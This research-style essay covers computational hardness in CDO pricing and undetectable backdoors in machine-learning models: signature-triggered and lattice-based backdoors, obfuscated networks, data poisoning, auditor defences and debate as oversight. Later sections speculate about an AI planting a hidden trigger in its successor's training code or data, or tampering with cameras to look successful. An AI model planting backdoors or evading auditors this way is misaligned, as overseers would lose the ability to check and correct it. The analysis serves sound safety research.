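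The cost of complexity is the part of the lemon cost that comes from buyers' limited computing power. It is the largest difference in average lemon cost between honest securities and rigged ones that such buyers cannot tell apart. In the example with 600 securities, it would be about $1.52 million if the tampering were actually hidden from these buyers.

The main results below omit constants and smaller terms. A good class pays 1/2 on average, so 2*n* lemon classes cost *n* if the bank sells the loans directly.

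| Product | Lemon cost if buyers can rule out a trap | Lemon cost if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*), far below *n* | *n* · √(*N*/*M*), far above *n* |
| CDOs with ordinary tranches | *n* · *N*/(*MD*) | *n* · √(*N*/(*MD*)) |
| Binary CDO made of binary CDOs | close to 0 | *N*/4 |
| Tranched CDO made of tranched CDOs | close to 0 | *n* · √(*N*/(*MD*)) |

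The worst case is a binary CDO made of other binary CDOs. Rigging one removes *N*/4, the full amount it was supposed to pay, so the buyer almost certainly gets nothing.

Ordinary tranches do much better. When defaults pass the threshold, a senior tranche loses a little with each further default instead of losing everything, so one bad loan can never cost more than it was worth. Because *MD* is larger than *N*, the lemon cost stays below *n* even with a trap. The trap therefore removes only some of the benefit of pooling for tranched CDOs, and *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the paper, overstates the result when it concludes that CDOs cannot alleviate the lemons problem under the dense-subgraph assumption. Arora and colleagues reply in part that real securities behave more like binary ones than their contracts suggest, because even a small loss can bring a rating downgrade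 and lawsuits.

They also calculate what the bank loses when buyers react sensibly. Here they adapt a model by the economist Peter DeMarzo, in which a seller shows confidence in a product by keeping part of it. Keeping it is expensive, since the seller values a dollar of future income at only 90 cents. In their illustration a tenth of the classes are lemons, and the losses are percentages of what the assets would be worth if all were good:

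| | Seller's loss | Share the seller can sell |
|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | 6.23% | 31% |
| Binary CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing power | 2.34% | 88% |
| Binary CDOs, limited buyers | 8.54% | 6% |

The shares in the last column follow from the paper's formulas. A seller who sold nothing would lose 9%, so a hidden trap, or even the possibility of one, nearly closes the market. The losses for binary CDOs depend on the paper's example payoff ranges. These losses also seem to be based on the payoff of a set with no lemons, though the seller in the illustration has some. Using the middle of each range instead gives losses of about 1.9% and 7.5%, and the order stays the same.

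In this model, even an honest bank bears the loss. Buyers know they could not detect tampering, so they pay as if it had occurred, and the bank has no known way to prove that it had not.

### How realistic the market is

Some of the model's simplifications favour the buyer. Buyers know exactly how likely good and bad loans are to default, and every sale is public, so the bank cannot show each customer only part of its portfolio. Buyers in the market before 2008 had neither advantage. Arora and colleagues also show that their results hold in a more realistic model, where loans in the same class tend to default together but don't always.

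Soon after the paper appeared, readers of *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that buyers might need only an approximate price. In the paper's argument, however, an estimate accurate enough to price the rigged securities lower would also distinguish them from honest ones, which the assumption rules out for every polynomial-time method.

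The reader who raised this objection also pointed out that a problem can be hard in general but manageable at the sizes that occur in practice. Barak conceded in the comments that the paper hadn't studied actual derivatives, but argued that the complications of real markets should only make the buyer's task harder. This argument is only partly convincing. Complications do give a bank more places to hide things, but real investors can also investigate the loans themselves, which the model forbids. An investor who checks borrowers' incomes and has some houses reappraised may learn which classes are lemons without solving a graph problem.

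According to the post, the buyer's problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. That would show only that some sets of securities are hard to check, whereas the bank needs the ones it sells to be hard to check. The dense-subgraph assumption is about typical cases, so it is the right kind of assumption for hidden flaws, but it is also stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ.

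Nobody seems to have tested the theory on real securities. Arora and colleagues expect such a test to be difficult, because there is no public record of each firm's trades and well-designed tampering may be impossible to prove afterwards. The paper shows that such tampering is possible under its assumptions, but not whether any bank did it.

### Waiting for the defaults

In the simplest version of the model, a buyer can detect the bank's tampering after seeing which loans default. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, but the chance that all 60 loans in a good class default is about one in a billion billion. The buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes and count how many went into each security.

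Arora and colleagues then make the lemons harder to identify. In their example, default rates range evenly from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Lemons still default more on average (65%, compared with 50% for good classes), so a seller still profits from concentrating them. But half of the good classes now look just like lemons, even after the defaults.

For a somewhat different kind of random graph, the paper proves that if finding the trap is hard before the defaults, it remains hard afterwards. In that graph, however, the rigged securities contain more loans than they should, so a buyer can easily tell from the totals that someone has tampered. The theorem therefore concerns only the difficulty of showing where the tampering is. It doesn't establish the claim in CITP's post that a buyer who had lost money couldn't prove that any tampering occurred.

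### Taking the choice away from the bank

The bank can set this trap only because it chooses where each loan goes. It could not do so if a trusted public source of random numbers assigned the loans instead. A reader of CITP's post suggested letting the buyer and seller each control part of the random procedure. A contract could also require the bank to pay a large fine if anyone ever finds a dense patch in its portfolio.

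Arora and colleagues doubt that either remedy would work smoothly. Real banks assemble securities under many constraints, so the arrangement is never purely random and may contain a dense patch that the bank doesn't know about. A buyer might find that patch by luck or heavy computing and collect the fine from an honest bank. Limiting the fine to the security's value doesn't solve this, because a buyer who has secretly found a patch could wait to see how the loans perform before deciding whether to cancel the deal.

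These doubts seem more serious for fines than for public randomness. A fine requires someone to find the patch, which is the original hard problem, while public randomness prevents the bank from planting it. If the constraints allow more than one arrangement, the bank could use public random numbers to choose among them.

The bank could also make tampering easier to detect by selling a different kind of security. One that depends on the total number of defaults is easy to rig because a few multiples of √*D* lemons are enough. Arora and colleagues suggest other formulas that the bank could rig only by controlling many more of the loans, which would make the hidden cluster dense enough for known algorithms to find. Their 2011 article says they had already shown such a design, but the 2012 version of the paper leaves the construction to a future paper.

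### The assumption after October 2026

*Technical Perspective* warned that the dense-subgraph assumption might be false and called for computer scientists to study it. They have not refuted it, but several better-known assumptions about hard problems were refuted in October 2026.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) records that OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. According to *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is a little slower than exponential but still far faster than polynomial.

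This doesn't help a buyer of CDOs. Szeider (2026) worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed on their blog, aren't relevant to the buyer either, because they concern how much anyone can speed up problems that computers already solve in polynomial time.

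The refutation did remove one piece of indirect support. In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that dense patches are hard to find in the worst case. The day after OpenAI's announcement, he posted a version based on a substitute called Almost-ETH. *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem* (2026) states that, under Almost-ETH, even if a graph contains *k* dots that are all joined to one another, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find *k* dots with even a small fraction of the possible lines between them. That fraction shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. But this result is about the hardest graphs, and a bank needs typical ones to be hard.

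Better evidence about typical graphs comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a graph of *n* dots in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Then *k* dots are picked at random and all joined to one another, forming a clique. In a graph with a million dots, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 dots, so a clique of 200 would not arise by chance. Yet known polynomial-time methods need a planted clique of about √*n* dots, here roughly 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have not overcome this limit and that several broad families of algorithms provably cannot. Researchers have shown that if no efficient method can, as is conjectured, some planted dense subgraphs are also hard to detect.

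The low-degree method, a common way to predict which of these problems are hard, has become less reliable. It tests whether any fairly simple formula computed from a graph's lines, such as a count of triangles or other small patterns, separates planted graphs from random ones. According to the low-degree conjecture, if no such formula does, no efficient algorithm will either, at least after some random noise is added to the graph. Buhai and colleagues found a counterexample to one form of the conjecture in 2025, and Mao found one for graphs in 2026.

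Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, note that the method has nonetheless predicted thresholds that match the best known algorithms for many problems, including planted cliques and planted dense subgraphs. They also prove that the prediction is correct for certain planted patterns. For these patterns, if the simple formulas fail, no test of any kind works once noise is added. But in graphs with as many lines as a bank's portfolio, their theorem applies only if the planted pattern is nearly tree-like, and a booby trap is not. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, still finds the method valuable and uses it to give a simpler argument for an earlier conclusion that locating a planted dense subgraph is hard.

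Cryptographers also still rely on planted cliques. In November 2026, in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues built a public-key encryption scheme whose security follows from a version of the planted clique conjecture and a conjecture about solving noisy equations. They also discuss an older assumption about small subgraphs hidden in sparse bipartite graphs, closely related to the one about CDOs. Low-degree methods provably cannot break this older assumption, but nobody knows how to derive it from the standard planted clique conjecture.

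As of December 2026, the dense-subgraph assumption is still plausible, though it has less support than the planted clique conjecture. The recent refutations don't contradict it, but they justify less confidence than a reader of the paper might have had in 2011. An AI model overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which experts had relied on for many years.

### From loans to AI-designed artifacts

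The bank in this proof is no more capable than its customers. It only needs to know which loans are bad and place them accordingly, which takes very little computing. A buyer who is far more intelligent and has much faster computers will still miss the tampering if finding it takes more than polynomial time. If an AI designer can plant a flaw of this kind, making the auditor as capable as the designer won't be enough to catch it.

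For some other products that are hard to price, an auditor can catch up with a trader by buying more computers. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* studies options whose value depends on other options. With three layers and a required accuracy of one part in 1,000, pricing takes around 10^18 steps, and the trader with more computing power has an advantage.

White-box access doesn't let the buyer of CDOs detect tampering either, even though the buyer can read the complete list of loans in every security and those lists contain the evidence. Barak commented under CITP's post that the simulations used in practice to price derivatives would also miss a planted dense subgraph.

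But the buyer has no way to test the parts, while an auditor of software often does. An auditor can run one function of a program separately, or check one step of a proof. In the small example, a buyer who learned which 50 classes were lemons could find the trap by counting the lemons in each of the 600 securities. The result applies best to artifacts made of many parts whose quality only the designer knows.

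The bank's tampering is also easier to hide because honestly assembled securities are supposed to look random. Most of a program is not random. A programmer usually has a reason for putting two pieces of code together, and a reviewer can ask for it. An AI system that picks a million training examples from a much larger collection is more like the bank. Many selections would be equally acceptable, nobody expects a reason for each example, and the system may know things about the examples that its overseers don't. The overseers could copy the remedy for CDOs by letting the system decide which examples are eligible and using their own random numbers to choose among them. The system could still tamper with the list of eligible examples, but it would no longer control how they are combined.

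## Proofs about hidden behaviour planted in machine-learning models

A bank that buys a trained model has much the same problem as an investor who buys a CDO. Suppose the bank pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on old applications, but the company may have added a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The company could then sell these changes to applicants.

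Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can add to any classifier a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. For certain training methods, reading the weights won't reveal it either.

In their definition, the designer's training procedure produces a tampered classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time auditor can distinguish tampered classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than chance.

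### A lock that only the designer can open

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to show where they came from. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The designer adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works as before. To trigger the backdoor, the designer signs the message part and hides the signature in minor details of the signature part.

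An auditor who found even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original would have forged a signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forgery is infeasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit number also escapes random testing, but that number has to appear somewhere in the program, where a reader can find it and use it. A signature check contains only the verification key, so someone who reads the code can see the check but can't produce a signature that passes it. A loan classifier has no obvious need for a signature check, though, so finding one may be enough to reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check in this construction, but they show that a network of about four layers can perform it, which might make it less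 conspicuous inside a large model.

A model can also evade auditors without cryptography if they can only ask it questions. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that these auditors cannot distinguish a model that exactly imitates a weaker one from the weaker model itself, because both give the same replies.

The bank might train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt any backdoor, but the designer can defeat this by adding one layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change in it, so it would leave this network, including the backdoor, unchanged. However, the bank would presumably notice that it could not train the model.

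### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box proof concerns a simple kind of model based on random Fourier features. The trainer draws many random vectors *g* and, for each one, computes cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)), where *x* is the input, *b* is a random offset and ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). Training determines only the weight given to each cosine. The model's answer is the sign of the weighted total.

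A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g* so that ⟨*g*, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨*g*, *k*⟩ is 7.5, a cosine of cos(2π × 0.10) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 7.60) = −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

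The auditor can read every *g*, but to notice the tampering, they would have to discover that the vectors fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along one unknown direction. Earlier work had shown that distinguishing such vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. Researchers believe it is infeasible to find a grid point close to the origin given only long, skewed steps that generate the grid, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on this difficulty.

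This proof has a firmer basis than the CDO theorem. A test that caught the backdoor in typical models would also solve the hardest lattice problems, whereas the CDO proof assumes directly that its problem is hard on typical graphs.

The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could therefore receive a tampered model even if it demanded a mathematical proof that the company had run the right code on the right data. As with CDOs, the remedy is to take the random choices away from the designer. The bank can supply the random numbers itself, or several servers can generate them jointly. This works if the bank is buying only computing power, but it helps much less if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to choose the training method, because then there is no agreed procedure to verify.

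The backdoor also has a weakness, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to obtain *k*, then trigger the backdoor on any input. The models are also very simple, with a single layer of random features that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, based on the planted clique problem. Modern networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then changes them, and the paper leaves open whether the hidden structure could survive.

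### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided that honest designers obfuscate their networks before handing them over. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

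The designer adds a check that compares a number computed from the input with a stored target. The computation uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed of, say, 128 bits into a 256-bit string that looks random. In the tampered network, the target is the generator's output for a seed that the designer knows, and an input containing that seed can activate the backdoor.

The proof compares the tampered network with a harmless version whose target is 256 truly random bits. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible targets have a seed, so a random target almost certainly has none, and the check can never pass. The harmless version then behaves exactly like the clean network, which has no check, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Because the generator is pseudorandom, nobody can feasibly tell its output from a random target. The tampered network is therefore indistinguishable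 from the harmless version, and so from the clean network. The designer also adds a signature check so that people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, where the designer hides the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An overseer can also refuse obfuscated networks, so that this proof no longer applies, but that wouldn't make ordinary networks readable.

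### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't judge a model in advance may still be able to judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker picks a function from an agreed class, and a trigger input is then chosen at random. The attacker must produce a second function from the class that gives a different answer from the first on the trigger, but on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The auditor receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

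The auditor needs the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would show which function was the original, and the auditor could only guess.

An auditor with unlimited computing power wins if the class of functions is simple enough. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The auditor labels some random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new model on them and runs it on the suspect input. A small enough sample will probably contain none of the altered inputs, so the new model predicts the original function's output. The auditor repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

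The proof implies a failure rate of at most about 15*d*ε. With *d* = 100 and a function altered on one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the bound is 0.15%. With the same ε and *d* = 100,000, which is still small for a neural network, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing.

The fresh training can take exponential time, but an efficient auditor can win if some efficient method can learn every function in the class. For the class of all programs of moderate size, however, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor does noticeably better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This holds even if the attacker changes the function only on the trigger.

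Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million follows a path of more than 30 tests. If the tampered tree differs from the original on only one input in 10^19, the trigger must follow such a long path in at least one of the two trees. The trigger is chosen at random, so it almost never follows a long path in the original. The auditor therefore only has to flag inputs that follow long paths in the tree under audit.

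This defence looks at how the tree reaches its answer and doesn't need to learn the whole function. Christiano and colleagues would like to see similar defences for other kinds of model, but have few examples. They also give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, to the simple approach of watching for rare combinations of inputs. In his tampered logical formula, every component receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor using this approach would see nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

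### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Auditors can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) begins with a program that should add or subtract two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs.

To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Without knowing where the errors are, the user can repeat the procedure with new values of *u* and take the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and with 501 it is wrong less than once in a million.

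For models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs, the auditor picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input being checked. The auditor queries the model at those two points and extrapolates from its outputs to estimate the correct output for the original input. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the model is probably accurate there. The auditor repeats this and takes the median so that occasional wrong outputs don't affect the result. This can still work if the designer has corrupted the model's outputs for the original input and everything near it, because the auditor rarely queries that region. The 2022 paper's suggestion of averaging the model's outputs over nearby inputs fails in that case.

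The procedure needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables *n*. But it magnifies errors, so the theorem guarantees an answer within a tolerance δ only if the suspect model is accurate to δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, that is 1/20,000 of the tolerance. If the noise in the true data is benign, another version needs less accuracy, and the designer cannot push that version's average answer up or down.

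A related method works for polynomials, where the error can grow by a factor of roughly (*nd*²)^*d* for *n* variables and degree *d*. With 100 variables and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants.

The strongest guarantee is for functions of yes-or-no inputs that consist mainly of a few strong parity patterns. A parity pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". These functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The auditor uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their strengths on trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same strong patterns, so the auditor gets a complete model that is statistically almost identical to a clean one.

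All these methods work with black-box access and against every backdoor that leaves the model accurate on average, including the undetectable ones. The auditor can easily test average accuracy, but must also know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers roughly follow one of these simple forms. That may be reasonable for some scientific measurements, but I know of no reason to expect the right answers to a language model's prompts to follow such a form. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

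### Backdoors planted through training data

Many attackers can't touch a model's weights or random numbers, but can slip examples into its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this restriction helps the auditor a great deal. The attacker has a secret rule that says which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. The proof has three steps:

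1. The attacker labels examples according to the rule and trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and rarely on anything else.
2. Anyone can then predict whether a new input is a trigger by seeing whether the model misbehaves on it. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the labelled examples.
3. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

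An attacker therefore can't use this route to install a rule as hard to learn as a digital signature, because any efficient procedure that installed the rule from labelled examples would also have learned it.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, four language models learned to follow it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the auditor's models did better than guessing on new inputs.

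The theorem assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work, and that the random numbers, starting weights and training settings do not depend on the rule. It also assumes that the model does not call an outside service to recognise triggers, and that the auditor has white-box access and knows the training procedure.

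Above all, the auditor needs a representative set of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a designer who wants to hide a flaw won't provide one. Kaneko also tried getting the labels from the tampered model itself, using a tool that searches for triggers. In this test, an input counted as a trigger if it contained all of a set number of secret strings. The method worked with moderate extra effort for up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search tool was also told which bad response to look for, which a real auditor often wouldn't know.

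### Two mechanisms with the same readings

An auditor may also fail to tell good behaviour from bad when nobody has hidden a key. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To check whether a number *n* is prime, the test raises a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*.

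Almost all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. The test gives the same result for a prime, which passes for a much simpler reason.

Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to define "prime" and asks an AI system for a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the system may well return a Carmichael number, a composite number that can pass the test. ARC worries that an AI system could similarly choose actions because it predicts that cameras will show happy people. The cameras would show this if people were happy or if somebody had tampered with the cameras. If no efficient test can tell which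 of these reasons underlies the system's prediction, reading its weights won't help.

Better tests do exist for primes. Dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent to 280 also gives 1, but halving it again to 140 gives 67. For a prime *n*, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be *n* − 1, here 560, so 561 is not prime. The Rabin–Miller test is based on this idea. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found such improvements in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the better test from the weaker one automatically.

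ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. Even so, the post's author saw only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Who controls what

The theorems about backdoors differ mainly in how much of the process the designer controls:

| What the designer controls | What the auditor has | Who wins |
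|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Answers to queries | The designer, using signatures |
| Only the random numbers, in certain one-layer models | All weights and training data | The designer |
| The finished network, where honest designers also obfuscate theirs | All weights | The designer |
| The function, but not which input is the trigger | The function and the suspect input | The auditor if the class is efficiently learnable; the designer for general programs |
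| The finished model, but not the true data | Answers to queries, and sometimes trusted data | The auditor, who can remove the backdoor if the truth has a known simple form |
| Only the labels of training examples | All weights, the training procedure and labelled triggers | The auditor, who can reconstruct the trigger rule |

An overseer therefore gains a lot by choosing the random numbers and running the training code independently of the designer. This becomes harder as AI systems do more of the work of training other models.

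### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

AI models found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, but none of the published ones breaks the assumptions behind the 2022 theorems. On 30 November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*) in the simplest case, which is only a little faster than polynomial growth. Against the encryption standards now in use, it would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical.

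The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack, using ordinary or quantum computers, on the main cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that those cryptosystems are secure. Other results in the same release strengthen their theoretical foundations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new attack does not break the lattice-based signature standards either, because it needs lattices with a far larger structured part than those standards use.

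Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, but says the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes one cryptographer's inference that the weaknesses concern a common family of elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use. Even if that is right, a designer could build the backdoor from a different signature scheme, so the theorem fails only if every signature scheme is broken.

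The obfuscation results need more assumptions. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 2021 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation that combines several hardness assumptions, one of which concerns mathematical objects that cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. These results therefore seem less secure than those based on signatures or unstructured lattices.

### What the theorems leave open for AI systems

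Nobody has proved that an AI system trained in the ordinary way could plant an undetectable flaw in itself or in a successor. In the 2022 and 2024 constructions, an attacker deliberately chooses the random numbers, the weights or the program. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well during training and badly when it no longer detects signs of training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in some looser sense. Their theorem doesn't establish how hard such a model would be to audit.

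Real models differ from the game in ways that help both attackers and auditors. A real model's bad behaviour need not work for a randomly chosen trigger, so defences that assume it does may fail. But developers can inspect the training process and data, which the auditor in the game cannot. In the obfuscation proof, an auditor who had the original key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

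An AI system that writes the training code for its successor is closer to the designer in these theorems, because it may control the random numbers and the starting weights. It could add a signature check to the successor, but someone reading the code or examining the network's structure might notice it. No theorem yet shows how to hide a backdoor from white-box auditors in a large network trained by gradient descent, unless overseers accept obfuscated networks.

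Kaneko's theorem may not protect the overseers from a system that supplies only training data, because it does not cover the case where the system tailors the inputs to a secret rule. A system that writes the examples chooses the inputs as well as the labels, so it could use such a rule to make them differ from the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work.

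## Theory of how a weaker auditor can get help: debate and checkable proofs

An auditor who cannot judge an artifact alone can get help in two ways. The auditor can reward a second AI system, about as capable as the designer, for exposing flaws, or require the designer to supply a proof, which a simple program can check, that the flaw is absent. Researchers have proved theorems about both methods, but a planted flaw can break the assumptions behind many of these theorems.

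### A debate about one wrong number

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge in a zero-sum game. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds and one system is defending an artifact it designed, the judge doesn't need to follow its whole case, because the other system will steer the debate to a point where the designer is wrong.

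Their paper illustrates this by counting primes. Suppose a designer says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and the rival says which. The designer then splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Designer's count | True count | Designer's counts for the two halves |
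|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 | |

The designer ends up defending the claim that 63 is prime, and the judge refutes it by dividing 63 by 7. The judge has checked six additions and one number. For all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate would take 1,000 rounds, although the range contains about 10^301 numbers.

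The same narrowing can work on code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The designer defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one call to a library, the designer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

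Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one side's answer can settle questions in NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof. Researchers have since run trials to test whether people judge well enough for this to work.

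Debate is closely related to interactive proofs, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a single prover, with no rival, is enough for every problem in PSPACE. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that those methods need a mathematically exact definition of the task. The main theorems fail if some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. Competing provers avoid this problem, because the judge can ask a person about the disputed step.

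### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose a computation has *m* elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. The designer writes down the result of every step. If the final result is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, and the rival gives the number of one such step. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then the step's result and its two inputs. The total is log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion steps.

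Using this method, the paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with input size. It gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. That is too optimistic as a general figure, because it is roughly the minimum when every bit of the input matters, and the method needs more if the original judge's check was long, though even 43 bits is very little to read.

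The number of bits only measures how much the auditor reads, though, and a person may need a lot of background to understand even one line of a contract. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, the rival may know that the designer is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

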